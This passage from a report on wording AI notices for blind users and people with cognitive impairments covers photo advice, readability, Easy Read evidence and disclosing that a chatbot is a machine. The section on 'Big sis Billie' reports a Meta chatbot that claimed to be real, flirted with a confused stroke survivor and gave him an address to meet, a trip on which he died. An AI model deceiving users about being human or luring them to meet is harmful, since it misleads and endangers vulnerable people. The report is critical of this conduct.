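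So when all ten readings agree, the app should say "Use by 17 May, read from one photo" and avoid words like "confirmed" or "verified". Photographing the bottle again from another angle is better than asking about the same photo several times, because the new photo may not show the crease. A barcode is an excellent check on what the product is, but an ordinary supermarket barcode doesn't contain the date.

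### Exploring the image by touch

ImageExplorer, a prototype that Lee, Herskovitz, Peng and Guo published in 2022, let blind people explore a picture by touch, in layers of increasing detail, instead of only hearing a caption. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made participants more sceptical of AI errors.

Touch probably helps because it gives people more chances to notice that something doesn't fit. A caption might say only "a family having dinner", but someone moving a finger around the picture might find an accordion where the plates should be and start to doubt the whole description.

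Touch exploration seems most useful for scenes, where the position of things matters and common sense can expose a mistake. It wouldn't help much with the packet of ham, because an AI that misreads the date in the caption would probably misread it again when the user touches it, and "17 May" is a plausible date to find on a label. Exploring by touch also takes time, so it suits a family photo better than a street sign.

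### Advice on retaking the photo

GPT-4.1 failed on 25.1% of faulty photos but only 1.5% of good ones, so a better photo could prevent more errors than any warning about a bad one. Sometimes a small change is enough. None of Garg and colleagues' four models recognised a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photo that cut off half of the first letter, but three recognised it in a nearly identical photo that included the whole letter.

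In the survey, 67% of those who answered the question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process, and most people needed two or three attempts. Seeing AI beeps to help people bring an object or its barcode into view, which 14 people praised and 27 criticised at least in part. Be My AI comments on the photo afterwards, and 26 of 47 people liked its feedback. Others said they couldn't tell from it whether the lighting, position or angle was at fault. Only six of the 86 people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough.

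One respondent explained that many people who have been blind since birth have no idea how to fix a photo. An instruction they can try, such as "Hold the phone still and move it back about a hand's width", is therefore more useful to them than "The image is blurry". Giving the advice before they take the photo is better still, because it saves them an attempt.

Too much advice about taking photos can teach people to blame themselves for an app's errors. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants blamed errors on "garbage in, garbage out", meaning bad lighting or holding the camera at the wrong distance. Bad photos do sometimes cause errors, but the models Garg and colleagues tested also got some good photos wrong. An app should ask for a new photo only when it has detected a fault. If the photo is fine and the readings still disagree, the app should tell the user, "The photo is clear, but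 I'm not sure which flavour this is." The user then knows that another photo may not help and can ask a person instead.

### What the cues cost

The most obvious drawback is extra listening time. At 300 words a minute, a screen reader takes 12 seconds to read a 60-word description and 108 seconds to read nine of them. An 80-word summary takes 16 seconds, which is reasonable for a medicine label but annoying for a can of soda. Support counts add to the burden on the listener when they follow every detail. One of Chen and colleagues' participants complained of hearing them "all the time" while trying to keep track of the disagreements.

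Users habituate to hedges too. If every answer contains "appears to be", the phrase doesn't help them tell a trivial doubt about a colour from a serious one about a dose. The wording should change with the problem, and an answer should have no hedge unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

The most serious drawback may be that users lose trust in correct answers. In Chen and colleagues' study, one participant questioned a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. The summary also lowered the average reliability rating from 5.78 to 3.93. Less trust was probably appropriate for such difficult images, but the study had no set of easy ones to test whether people would trust a description more when the models agreed and were right. Calibrated trust also requires trusting correct descriptions, and the method may simply make people more suspicious.

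How often a warning is justified depends heavily on the photo. Imagine a cue that catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 20% of correct ones, and apply it to GPT-4.1's error rates:

| | 1,000 good photos | 1,000 faulty photos |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 15 | 251 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 12 | 201 |
| Correct answers flagged | 197 | 150 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 6% | 57% |

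With good photos, 94% of the warnings would be false alarms, and users would be right to start ignoring them. More than half of the warnings on faulty photos would be justified. An app should therefore require stronger evidence of a problem before it warns about a good photo.

How much checking an answer needs also depends on the stakes. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants double-checks anything to do with medicine but doesn't care whether a can is Coke or Pepsi. Dey and colleagues recommend a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, which either the user or the context could switch on. Relying on the user alone to switch it on would miss some dangers, because a wrong answer to a harmless-looking question can have serious consequences. One respondent to Garg and colleagues' survey, whose husband is severely allergic to peaches, described an app confusing canned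 pears with canned peaches. Doses, allergens and use-by dates should probably get the extra checks in every mode, with the full list of disagreements available on request.

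## Wording notices for people with cognitive impairments

The message about the packet of ham gave a blind user two possible dates, a count of the readings and advice with an "unless" in it. Someone with an intellectual disability might do better with "Eat the ham by 12 May." The shorter message leaves out the uncertainty about the date, but the reader doesn't have to work out what to do about it.

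### Where the wording gets hard

A notice can be hard to use in several ways, and each puts a strain on a different ability. The examples here are invented.

| Ability | Wording that strains it | What the person has to do | Easier wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Answers may contain errors", shown once when the chat opens | Remember it until an answer matters, perhaps half an hour later | "Check this dose with a pharmacist", right beside the dose |
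| Attention | "Welcome! Your safety matters to us. Before you begin, please take a moment to…" | Keep reading until the danger comes up | The danger in the first sentence |
| Language | "Responses may be inaccurate and should not be relied upon unless verified" | Get through an abstract word, a negative and a condition | "This answer may be wrong. Ask your nurse." |
| Reasoning | "This answer is 80% likely to be correct" | Decide whether 80% is good enough for a tablet, and what to do if it isn't | "Do not take the tablet yet. Call your pharmacist." |

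After a brain injury, a person may understand every word and forget the whole message ten minutes later.

In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) tested short-term memory by asking people to repeat longer and longer strings of digits. The median was 4.5 digits among the 18 adults with intellectual disabilities or related conditions and 7 among the 18 adults without. Remembering digits is different from remembering sentences, but the gap suggests that people with intellectual disabilities would remember little of a long opening notice by the time they needed it.

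Conditional wording is the easiest of these problems for an AI product to remove. "If your question is about medication, consult a professional" leaves the reader to decide whether their question counts. A printed leaflet needs this wording because its writer can't know who will read it. A chatbot can usually detect whether a question is about medication, so it can show "Ask a pharmacist" with answers about medicines and leave it out elsewhere.

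### Plain language, Easy Read and the W3C guidance

The main international standard for plain language is ISO 24495-1, published in 2023. *Prompt-Based Simplification for Plain Language using Spanish Language Models* (2025) explains that the standard sets general principles for any language and subject, and that a text is plain if its intended readers can find, understand and use it. Writers typically address the reader directly, use the active voice and keep paragraphs short.

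Easy Read is stricter. *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?* lists its usual features as simple words, short sentences, little punctuation, large print, plenty of white space and pictures that support the text. Inclusion Europe, an organisation of people with intellectual disabilities and their families, also wants writers to explain any difficult word they keep, according to *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification*. Under Spain's more detailed national standard, writers should use the same word for the same thing throughout, keep subordinate clauses to a minimum and never make the reader infer anything. An international standard for easy-to-read text, ISO/IEC 23859, has existed since 2023.

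Here is one notice in three versions:

- **Original:** "Outputs may be inaccurate and should be independently verified prior to reliance."
- **Plain language:** "This answer may be wrong. Check it before you act on it."
- **Easy Read:** "This answer comes from a computer. The computer can be wrong. Ask someone you trust to check the answer." A photo shows two people looking at a phone together.

W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) is the fullest guidance for websites and apps. It advises designers to use clear, common words, avoid double negatives and nested clauses, help people keep their focus, and never make a task depend on memory. The 2021 version is still the latest, but Julie Rawe, who works on the guidance, says in the Institute on Community Integration's *Adding Plain Language Standards to the WCAG* that her group is updating it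 and adding more on mental health.

A site can meet WCAG 2 without following W3C's cognitive guidance, according to W3C, and the WCAG criterion on reading level is at AAA, the strictest level. A product can therefore pass at AA with a notice that few people with intellectual disabilities understand. WCAG 3.0 may change this, but it was still heavily in development in February 2026, according to AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026).

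W3C has begun to address chatbots specifically. Its *For Review* (2026) announced first drafts of research modules on conversational interfaces, online safety and supported decision-making. But the *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026) are mainly source material for W3C's working groups, so a designer who needs to word a disclaimer today still has to rely on the 2021 note.

### Does Easy Read work?

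Health services have used the Easy Read format for two decades, but the evidence for it is thin. *Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Chinn and Homeyard, 2016) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to show that the format works. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and reached much the same conclusion. Half of those studies involved seven or fewer people with intellectual disabilities, and most had no control group.

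Only four of the 29 were experiments that tested what people had learned:

- In a randomised trial with 60 people, simpler wording did not significantly improve understanding or recall. The participants' own language ability predicted their scores better than the version they read.
- A second experiment found significant gains in knowledge that lasted six months, but supporters were helping participants throughout.
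- A set of single-case studies found that people gave more correct answers with Easy Read, and more still when someone talked them through it.
- In a pilot study everyone answered every question correctly, but the researchers had not checked what people knew beforehand.

People with intellectual disabilities mostly said they valued the materials, and many said they felt more confident. Some disagreed, including participants in one study who said the leaflets belonged "in the bin".

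The results may be weak partly because much "Easy Read" material is hard to read. Several of the studies ran readability formulas on leaflets already in use and found an average reading age of 13 to 14, while research suggests aiming for about 8. Sixteen of the 29 publications described materials that were inaccurate, incomplete, badly laid out or too difficult. Wilson and colleagues also counted 20 different guidance documents across the studies. These trials are therefore better evidence of how well Easy Read works as organisations produce it than of how well the best version could work.

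Säuberli and colleagues had better materials. Professional editors and an AI model had each simplified the same twelve German texts of 100 to 600 words. Each participant read one version of each text, either the original or one of the two simplifications, and answered four multiple-choice questions about it. The people with intellectual disabilities got 47.5% right and the comparison group 92.8%. Guessing would have given about 25%.

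The professional versions were clearly easier for the comparison group. They were also the easiest for the people with intellectual disabilities, and the originals were the hardest, but these differences were small and uncertain. Some of the people with intellectual disabilities went through the text at thousands of words a minute, which means they skipped it. They tended to go through the originals faster than either simplified version, so people may be more likely to start reading a page that looks simple. That matters for notices because most people are inclined to skip them.

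### Testing the rules one at a time

A few researchers have tested single rules instead of whole leaflets. In *Easy Language under test*, González Sordé (2026) tracked the eye movements of 26 adults with intellectual disabilities and 26 without as they read short Catalan texts. The table combines her results for the adults with intellectual disabilities with results from earlier studies that she and Säuberli et al. review.

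| Rule | Participants with intellectual disabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add pictures | 26 adults | 55.7% correct with photos, 56.7% with drawings, 53.8% with neither; no significant difference |
| Avoid pronouns | The same 26 | No significant effect on understanding |
| Avoid subordinate clauses | The same 26 | No effect on how hard the text seemed; understanding not tested |
| Avoid negatives | 28 adults | Negatives caused hardly any problems |
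| Use common words | Small Swedish and Spanish studies | People read common words faster, but did not understand more |
| One idea per sentence | 28 students | Texts with more sentences were harder to understand |

The rules may still be useful despite these results. A modest benefit can easily go undetected in an experiment with 26 people. González Sordé's texts also followed the other Easy Read rules, so she was testing whether one more adjustment helps when the text is already simple. Putting a pronoun back into such a text is very different from publishing a paragraph of legal language.

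The last row suggests that splitting sentences gives the reader the extra work of connecting the pieces. In "The photo is blurred. The dose may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist", the reader has to infer that the blur is the reason for the other two sentences. "The dose may be wrong because the photo is blurred" states the connection. González Sordé cites a brain-imaging study that found no justification for splitting "because" sentences in two.

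### What prescription labels teach

The best experiments on short warnings tested pharmacy labels. Many participants read poorly, but the researchers did not select people with cognitive impairments, so the percentages don't apply to people with dementia or intellectual disability. But the labels are about as long as an AI notice, and misunderstanding them can be just as harmful.

In *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed eight common labels to 251 patients at a public clinic in Louisiana and asked about each one, "What does this label mean to you?" An answer counted as correct only if it covered everything on the label. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the labels, by the patient's reading level in US school grades.

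| Label | 6th grade or below | 7th–8th grade | 9th grade or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take with food" | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" | 46% | 85% | 78% |
| "For external use only" | 8% | 64% | 78% |
| "Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date)" | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| "Do not take dairy products, antacids, or iron preparations within 1 hour…" | 0% | 6% | 14% |

Even the best readers mostly failed the labels with several instructions. The scoring partly explains this, since three instructions give a patient three chances to leave something out. These labels also used harder words. But a patient who leaves out an instruction such as "refrigerate" has still missed something important.

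"For external use only" is short and scored below first grade on the readability scale that Davis and colleagues used, but nearly all of the weakest readers didn't understand it. The researchers suggest this is because the wording is unfamiliar and doesn't name an action. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't name an action either.

One misreading of the "swallow whole" label was "Chew pill and crush before swallowing". This qualifies the reassuring result about negatives in the earlier table. A reader who misses the word "not" on a label does the opposite of what it says, which is more serious than misunderstanding a detail in a news story. "Swallow the tablet whole" is safer because it doesn't contain the word "not".

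Some of the same researchers then rewrote the labels. Northwestern University's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010) reports that they tested nine of them with 500 patients in Chicago and Shreveport. One group saw the standard labels, another saw simpler wording, and a third saw the simpler wording with icons that patients had helped to develop. The shares of correct interpretations were 80%, 91% and 92%, in that order, according to Disabled World. The icons added only one percentage point overall, but AHRQ PSNet's *Improving prescription drug warnings to promote patient comprehension* reports that they helped people with low or marginal health literacy.

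The best rewrites describe what the person will see or do. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* gives examples from a study of 85 adults, over half of them with limited health literacy. "External" became "on your skin", and "prolonged or excessive exposure" became "limit your time in the sun". In an AI notice, "verify critical information" can likewise become "ask your bank before you send money".

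Michael Wolf, one of the researchers, also argued for fewer warnings, because each extra one distracts patients from the instructions that matter. A chatbot that puts a caveat on recipes and film recommendations makes its warning about a dose easier to overlook.

### What a readability formula measures

Many organisations check simple wording with a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the most common, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

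grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

ChatGPT's familiar disclaimer reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It has 7 words, 2 sentences and 14 syllables if "ChatGPT" counts as four, so the grade is

0.39 × 3.5 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 ≈ 9.4.

Here is a rewrite for an answer about medicine: "This answer may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist before you take the pills." It has 13 words, 2 sentences and 17 syllables:

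0.39 × 6.5 + 11.8 × 1.31 − 15.59 ≈ 2.4.

The rewrite is longer but scores seven grades easier. It is probably the better notice, but the score is a poor reason to think so, because much of the difference comes from the product's name. A program that counts "ChatGPT" as one syllable would put the same original at grade 4.3. In a text this short, one word can change the score by several grades.

The score doesn't depend on what the notice means. "This answer is not wrong. Ask a pharmacist before you take the pills" has the same number of words, sentences and syllables as the rewrite, so it also scores 2.4, even though its first sentence means the opposite. Reversing the order of the words wouldn't change the score either. The formula also doesn't measure whether the notice appears at the right moment, whether the reader knows what a pharmacist does, or whether they can reach one.

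Readability formulas can also give conflicting scores. The scale that rated "For external use only" below first grade uses sentence length and word frequency, while Flesch-Kincaid uses syllables and rates the same phrase at grade 6.6. Wilson and colleagues add that these formulas were developed for people without disabilities and ignore pictures and layout. A low score is almost no evidence that a notice is easy to understand, though a high score on a long document is a good reason to edit it.

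### Letting an AI simplify the text

A language model can rewrite any notice in seconds, and the results for general readers are encouraging. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a randomised study with 4,563 people and 31 texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Those who read an AI-simplified version answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly and rated the texts a third of a point easier on a five-point scale. The researchers designed their method to lose as little information as possible, but they did not test it on people with cognitive impairments, and a passage from a scientific article is very different from a two-line warning.

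Säuberli and colleagues wrote 48 questions based on the original texts, but the AI-simplified versions no longer contained the correct answer to nine of them (19%), in some cases because the model had deleted the sentence with the relevant fact. The researchers left these questions out of the comparison, so the results don't reflect this loss. Even with those questions excluded, the AI versions helped people with intellectual disabilities only modestly, and the comparison group found them no easier than the originals.

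The people with intellectual disabilities nevertheless rated the AI versions as slightly easier than the originals. Evidently, a text can feel simpler even when readers don't understand it much better, and they can't tell when a sentence has been removed.

That model was small and trained before today's chatbots, and Säuberli and colleagues expected newer models to do better. Current models very likely omit far less, but a notice has so few spare words that a single omission can ruin it. For example, a model might shorten "Do not stop taking your tablets without talking to your doctor" to "Stop taking your tablets and talk to your doctor", which is fluent and easy to read but dangerous.

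Most notices can avoid this risk, because a product has a limited number of them and a person can write each one once and test it with the people it is for. When a warning has to include specific details, the safest method is fixed wording with gaps, such as "The label may say ___ or ___. Ask a pharmacist which is right." The AI fills in the two doses but doesn't change the instruction.

### Which findings apply to whom

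| Group | Evidence about wording | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability | Small experiments and reviews, mostly on health leaflets and general texts | Some benefit from professional simplification, but inconsistent; no measurable benefit from pictures |
| Autism | Some of Säuberli and colleagues' participants, without separate results | Nothing specific |
| Dementia, brain injury, aphasia | None of the experiments above | Only inference from what each condition impairs |
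| Low literacy | The two prescription-label studies | Familiar words and one instruction at a time; icons for the weakest readers |
| General readers | The 2025 study of AI simplification | A small gain from careful AI simplification |

The gap in the third row is serious because those conditions affect so many people. Wilson and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone whose impairment began in adulthood from their review. Easy Read was developed for people with lifelong intellectual disabilities. Someone with early dementia may have read contracts for forty years and still have the vocabulary to do so. For that person, moving the warning next to the answer would probably help more than replacing "incorrect" with "wrong". For someone with aphasia, simpler words may help more than moving the warning, and a button that reads the notice aloud would help those who understand speech better than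 print.

Age matters even without a diagnosis. In Davis and colleagues' study, patients aged 65 and over had about 1.7 times the odds of misinterpreting a label, after the researchers adjusted for literacy and other differences.

### Pictures, timing and saying it back

A picture is most useful when it shows something the person can do. Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005), in *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, tested five labels with 130 patients in Toronto. Everyone understood three of the labels completely with or without illustrations, so pictures could not improve comprehension of those three. Difficult notices need more help, but a message such as "may be wrong" is very hard to draw. A photo of someone showing a phone to a pharmacist shows the user what to do, which a warning triangle does not, and short alt text such as "Ask a pharmacist"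 gives a screen reader user the same message.

Photos also seem a safer choice than drawings. Nine of González Sordé's 26 participants with intellectual disabilities preferred photos, one preferred drawings, and most of the others had no preference. Some said the drawings were childish.

Repeating a warning works best when the person is about to act. If the general disclaimer reopened every ten minutes, people would only learn to close it. An app that has read out a medicine label could repeat "Check the dose with a pharmacist" when the user sets a reminder to take the tablets, so the user doesn't have to remember the first warning.

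Timing messages also lets an app limit each one to a single action. The label "Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date)" gives three instructions at once because it is fixed to the bottle. An app can say "Put the medicine in the fridge" on the first evening, "Shake the bottle" before each dose and "Throw the medicine away today" on the last day. If two actions belong together, the more urgent one should come first, on its own line.

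Asking people whether a notice was clear is a poor way to find out whether they understood it. González Sordé's participants with intellectual disabilities rated the texts with and without pictures as fairly easy (1.69 out of 4 for difficulty), but got only 55% of the answers right. She suggests that they either misjudged their understanding or did not like to admit they were struggling.

Nurses and pharmacists often ask patients to explain an instruction in their own words. Davis and colleagues did this too, and discovered that someone planned to crush the pills. A chatbot could similarly ask, "What will you do before you take the tablet?" If the user gives a wrong answer, such as "take two", it can give the instruction again in different words. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI notices. The chatbot might misjudge a correct reply, and people would soon tire of being quizzed, so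 the method is best kept for the few warnings where a misunderstanding could injure someone.

Help from another person does not always work. In 16 of the studies Wilson and colleagues reviewed, people with intellectual disabilities valued having a supporter explain the text. The randomised trial found no significant gain from this support, but González Sordé interprets the same trial as showing a benefit when people had both simple wording and support. In the single-case studies, talking a text through lowered the person's score in 17% of cases. "Ask someone you trust" is still good advice when the alternative is acting on a wrong dose, but the helper also needs to see the original notice.

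### Losing accuracy, and talking down

One of the two main complaints about simple wording is that it sacrifices accuracy, and sometimes it does. "Eat the ham by 12 May" leaves out that the app couldn't read the date clearly. The omission is defensible because a reader who knew about the doubt should still do the same thing. It would not be defensible if the two possible dates called for different actions, for example if one had already passed. A writer can keep every fact that could change what the person does and put the rest behind a button such as "Why?"

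The word "may" is usually worth keeping in a notice. "This answer is wrong" is simpler than "This answer may be wrong", but it is false most of the time, and a user who notices that will stop believing the warning.

Simplified text can also leave out choices, which is a more worrying loss. Some of the leaflets in Wilson and colleagues' review were biased towards getting the reader to comply. *How do Australian mental health services use easy read* found that mainstream hospital wards mostly used Easy Read to keep patients calm by telling them about routines and expectations, and staff noticed that patients complied more. Services that regularly included people with intellectual disabilities used the same format to help them make decisions and plan their treatment. One woman valued Easy Read instructions because they helped her manage her own medication, especially when she travelled abroad.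 "This app can misread medicine labels. A pharmacist can check for you" is about as easy to read as "Do not use this app for medicine", but it lets the reader decide.

The other complaint is that simple wording is condescending. It can be, as the childish drawings show, and people without disabilities may also dislike it. González Sordé cites an experiment in which 128 university students used a website in either standard or easy-to-read language. Those given the easy version took in the information better, but they needed longer to read it and liked it less.

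This is a reason to use plain language by default and offer Easy Read as a setting that anyone can turn on. "This answer may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist" is unlikely to offend a professor, but four illustrated sentences making the same point might. The product should save the setting so that people don't have to ask for it each time, and it should not switch someone to Easy Read because their spelling suggests a disability. A person with aphasia may type in fragments and still want the full explanation, read aloud.

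## Making clear that the user is talking to a machine

An identity disclosure may be as short as the letters "AI" under a chatbot's name. It works only if the user knows at the start that no human is writing to them, remembers this later, and draws the right conclusions from it. The last requirement is easy to overlook. For example, someone can accept that a companion chatbot is "an AI" and still expect it to visit on Sunday.

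| What a user may assume | What is usually true | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| "She could come and see me" | A chatbot has no body and no address | "I am a computer program. We cannot meet." |
| "He remembers me, as a friend would" | It may store some facts from earlier chats and lose others | "I may forget what you tell me." |
| "She knows about medicine, so she must be a nurse" | It can give medical information but has no licence and cannot examine anyone | "I am not a nurse or a doctor." |
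| "He will notice if something happens to me" | It does not check on people who stop typing | "I cannot check on you." |

*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* uses the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for mismatches between what a robot can do and what a person assumes it can do. It also cites researchers who doubt that a less lifelike design would prevent such mistakes among people with dementia, because people read human intentions into many kinds of machines.

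### Cues that go missing

In a messaging app, a sighted user can tell a chatbot from a friend by its picture or badge. A screen reader speaks the friend's messages and the chatbot's in the same synthetic voice, so a blind user can't tell from the voice which messages come from the chatbot.

Developers can fix this by putting the disclosure in the label that introduces each message. "ChatGPT said" is enough for anyone who knows the product, but "Rosie said" could refer to a person. "Rosie, AI chatbot, said" is two words longer, which adds 16 seconds over 40 messages read aloud at 300 words a minute.

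Chatbots that talk aloud create the opposite problem because their voices can imitate breathing and hesitation. In the voice experiment described earlier, blind listeners took both as signs of a human speaker.

The label "AI" is a weak cue because a capital I looks just like a lowercase L in many typefaces, so "AI" under a first name can be mistaken for the name "Al". Once users with memory loss forget the opening notice, they have only a friendly picture and first-person messages, all of which suggest a human.

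### The man who went to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. On 25 March 2025 he left home to catch a train to New York, where he expected to meet a woman called "Big sis Billie". Billie was a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered through Facebook Messenger. On the way he fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and he died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, draws on his family's account and the chat transcript.

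The top of the chat displayed the disclosure "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the chatbot's name, Billie, in smaller type. Her picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta says is meant to signal that a profile is authentic.

A person could easily read all of this and still believe Billie is a real woman. The opening text describes the messages but leaves the reader to infer that no woman is behind them, and the check mark suggests that there is one. The term "AI" may also mean little to some people. When Bue's daughter looked at his phone and said, "Mom, it's an AI," his wife, a retired nurse, replied, "It's a what?"

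The chatbot's own messages did the most to mislead Bue. He wrote, often in garbled sentences, that he'd had a stroke and was confused. According to Horwitz, he never expressed a wish for romantic role play. The chatbot declared feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

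His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if Billie hadn't claimed to be real. Nobody can know, since he also resisted his family's efforts to keep him there, which included hiding his phone and calling the police. But his family did not know that Billie was a chatbot, so when he asked whether Billie was real, only the chatbot could have told him.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it lets chatbots tell users they are real people. It did say that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. Horwitz obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, which run to more than 200 pages. The standards put no limits on chatbots claiming to be real or proposing to meet. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with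 children but kept those allowing it with adults. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter tested Billie and other Meta personas. They still often suggested meeting and assured him that they were real, and Billie proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan.

Much of the official response has concerned children. Senator Hawley's office's *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025) announced a US Senate investigation of Meta on 15 August 2025. The letter to Mark Zuckerberg, published as *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), also asked for safety reviews and incident logs that mentioned in-person meetups. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), also from the senator's office, reports that he sent document requests to Meta, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap a month later. BABL AI's *Senator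 Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that 44 state attorneys general wrote to demand stronger child-safety standards. It also reports that Meta announced stricter protections for teenagers in late August, but these would not have covered a 76-year-old man.

IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, condemned Meta over the death itself. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta. The citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* mentions both scams and "AI manipulation".

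IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) describes a November 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Meta's newer chatbot, Muse, had produced explicit role play and images resembling real women. Impersonating a real person is a different fault from inventing one, but either could lead a confused user to turn up at someone's home.

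### How people with dementia respond to talking machines

Bue's case shows that a cognitively impaired person can misunderstand a chatbot, but not how common this is. The studies below give only indirect evidence. Most record what carers and other professionals believe about people with dementia, and none tests whether people with intellectual disabilities know what a chatbot is.

*Enhancing prompt perception in dementia* cites trials in which some people with dementia successfully used voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo to build routines, ask the time, set reminders and get help with crosswords. But a person can do all this without knowing whether Alexa is a machine, so successful use is poor evidence of understanding. In the paper's own comparison of prompts, a human voice was the most effective sound for getting people to do the right thing. This creates a dilemma for designers,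 because the voice most likely to get an instruction across is also the easiest to mistake for a person.

People who are very confused may not respond to a spoken message. *Conversational System as Assistant Tool in Reminiscence Therapy* describes a study by Rudzicz and colleagues in which a mobile robot called ED gave spoken help with tasks to 10 people with dementia. Those with high levels of confusion were very likely to ignore the robot when it offered help, which accounted for 40% of the cases. The percentage is very rough because the study had only 10 participants, but spoken disclosures may still work worst for the users most likely to mistake a machine for a person.

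In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people and carers discussed giving Pepper, a humanoid robot, the voice of a family member. One professional caregiver thought that a client without advanced dementia would know Pepper was not a real person, but that one with advanced dementia might not. An older participant objected: "That would deceive me, I don't want that." A professional interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* had seen people with dementia mistake robots shaped like pets or babies for real ones.

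Opinions differ on how much this matters. The scoping review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* found 24 articles that raised concerns about deception or about treating AI as human. Some argued that letting someone mistake an AI for a human is particularly unethical if the person has dementia or a psychotic disorder. In *Caring over computing*, by contrast, a care professional who found that ChatGPT felt like personal contact saw no problem with a lonely person using it that way.

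### The dispute over repeated reminders

If users forget that they are talking to a machine, the obvious remedy is to remind them. New York, for example, requires a disclosure at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report by the US campaign group Public Citizen, explains why one notice may not be enough. It argues that people naturally assume anything able to talk is human, and that older people are among those at greater risk of manipulation. Each fluent reply then renews the impression that a person is there, while the user's memory of the notice fades.

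Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed this remedy in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that compulsory reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, and they question whether reminders would reduce attachment. Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence does not support the idea that people would be less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot. Campos-Castillo added that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or tease them.

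The researchers accept that carefully worded, well-timed reminders may help in some contexts. They want research on the best phrasing and on how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

Other evidence supports the point that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is a machine. Participants in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from AI, said their chats felt like talking with a good friend, though they knew the AI was not a living being. One expert quoted in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* thinks most users of AI companions do not believe the companions are human, and doubts that a simple disclosure would change much for these users. The same expert acknowledges that Bue's story shows some users will misunderstand.

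Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which participants told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more emotionally supportive, when they believed it was human. This seems to conflict with Campos-Castillo's explanation, but people who choose an AI confidant may differ from people who take part in an experiment. The study also tested the effect of beliefs about the chatbot, not of reminders, so it does not show whether reminding users every few hours that they are talking to a machine would help or hurt.

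The objections to reminders apply best to people who already know they are talking to a machine. For someone with memory loss, a reminder could restore a fact they need, but it is hard to time. If a man forgets each notice after ten minutes, a reminder every three hours leaves him uninformed for 170 of every 180 minutes. To keep him informed, the chatbot would have to remind him 18 times in three hours. Each reminder might be news to him, and it might upset him if he is fond of the chatbot.

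A three-hour timer would probably not have helped Bue either. The whole transcript is about a thousand words, so even at ten seconds a word, reading and writing it would have taken 2 hours 47 minutes.

Dementia care staff face a similar choice when a resident believes that a robot cat is alive. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* reports that staff often went along with the belief and gave more weight to the resident's wellbeing than to the deception. That seems defensible for a robot cat because the belief rarely leads to harm, whereas Bue's belief led him to leave the house at night. Like other warnings, a reminder that the user is talking to a machine is most useful just before the user acts, for example when the conversation turns to meeting, sending money or taking medicine. Reminders at these moments would also be rarer than timed ones, so they should cause less distress,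 though none of these studies tested them.

### How often chatbots state their own limits

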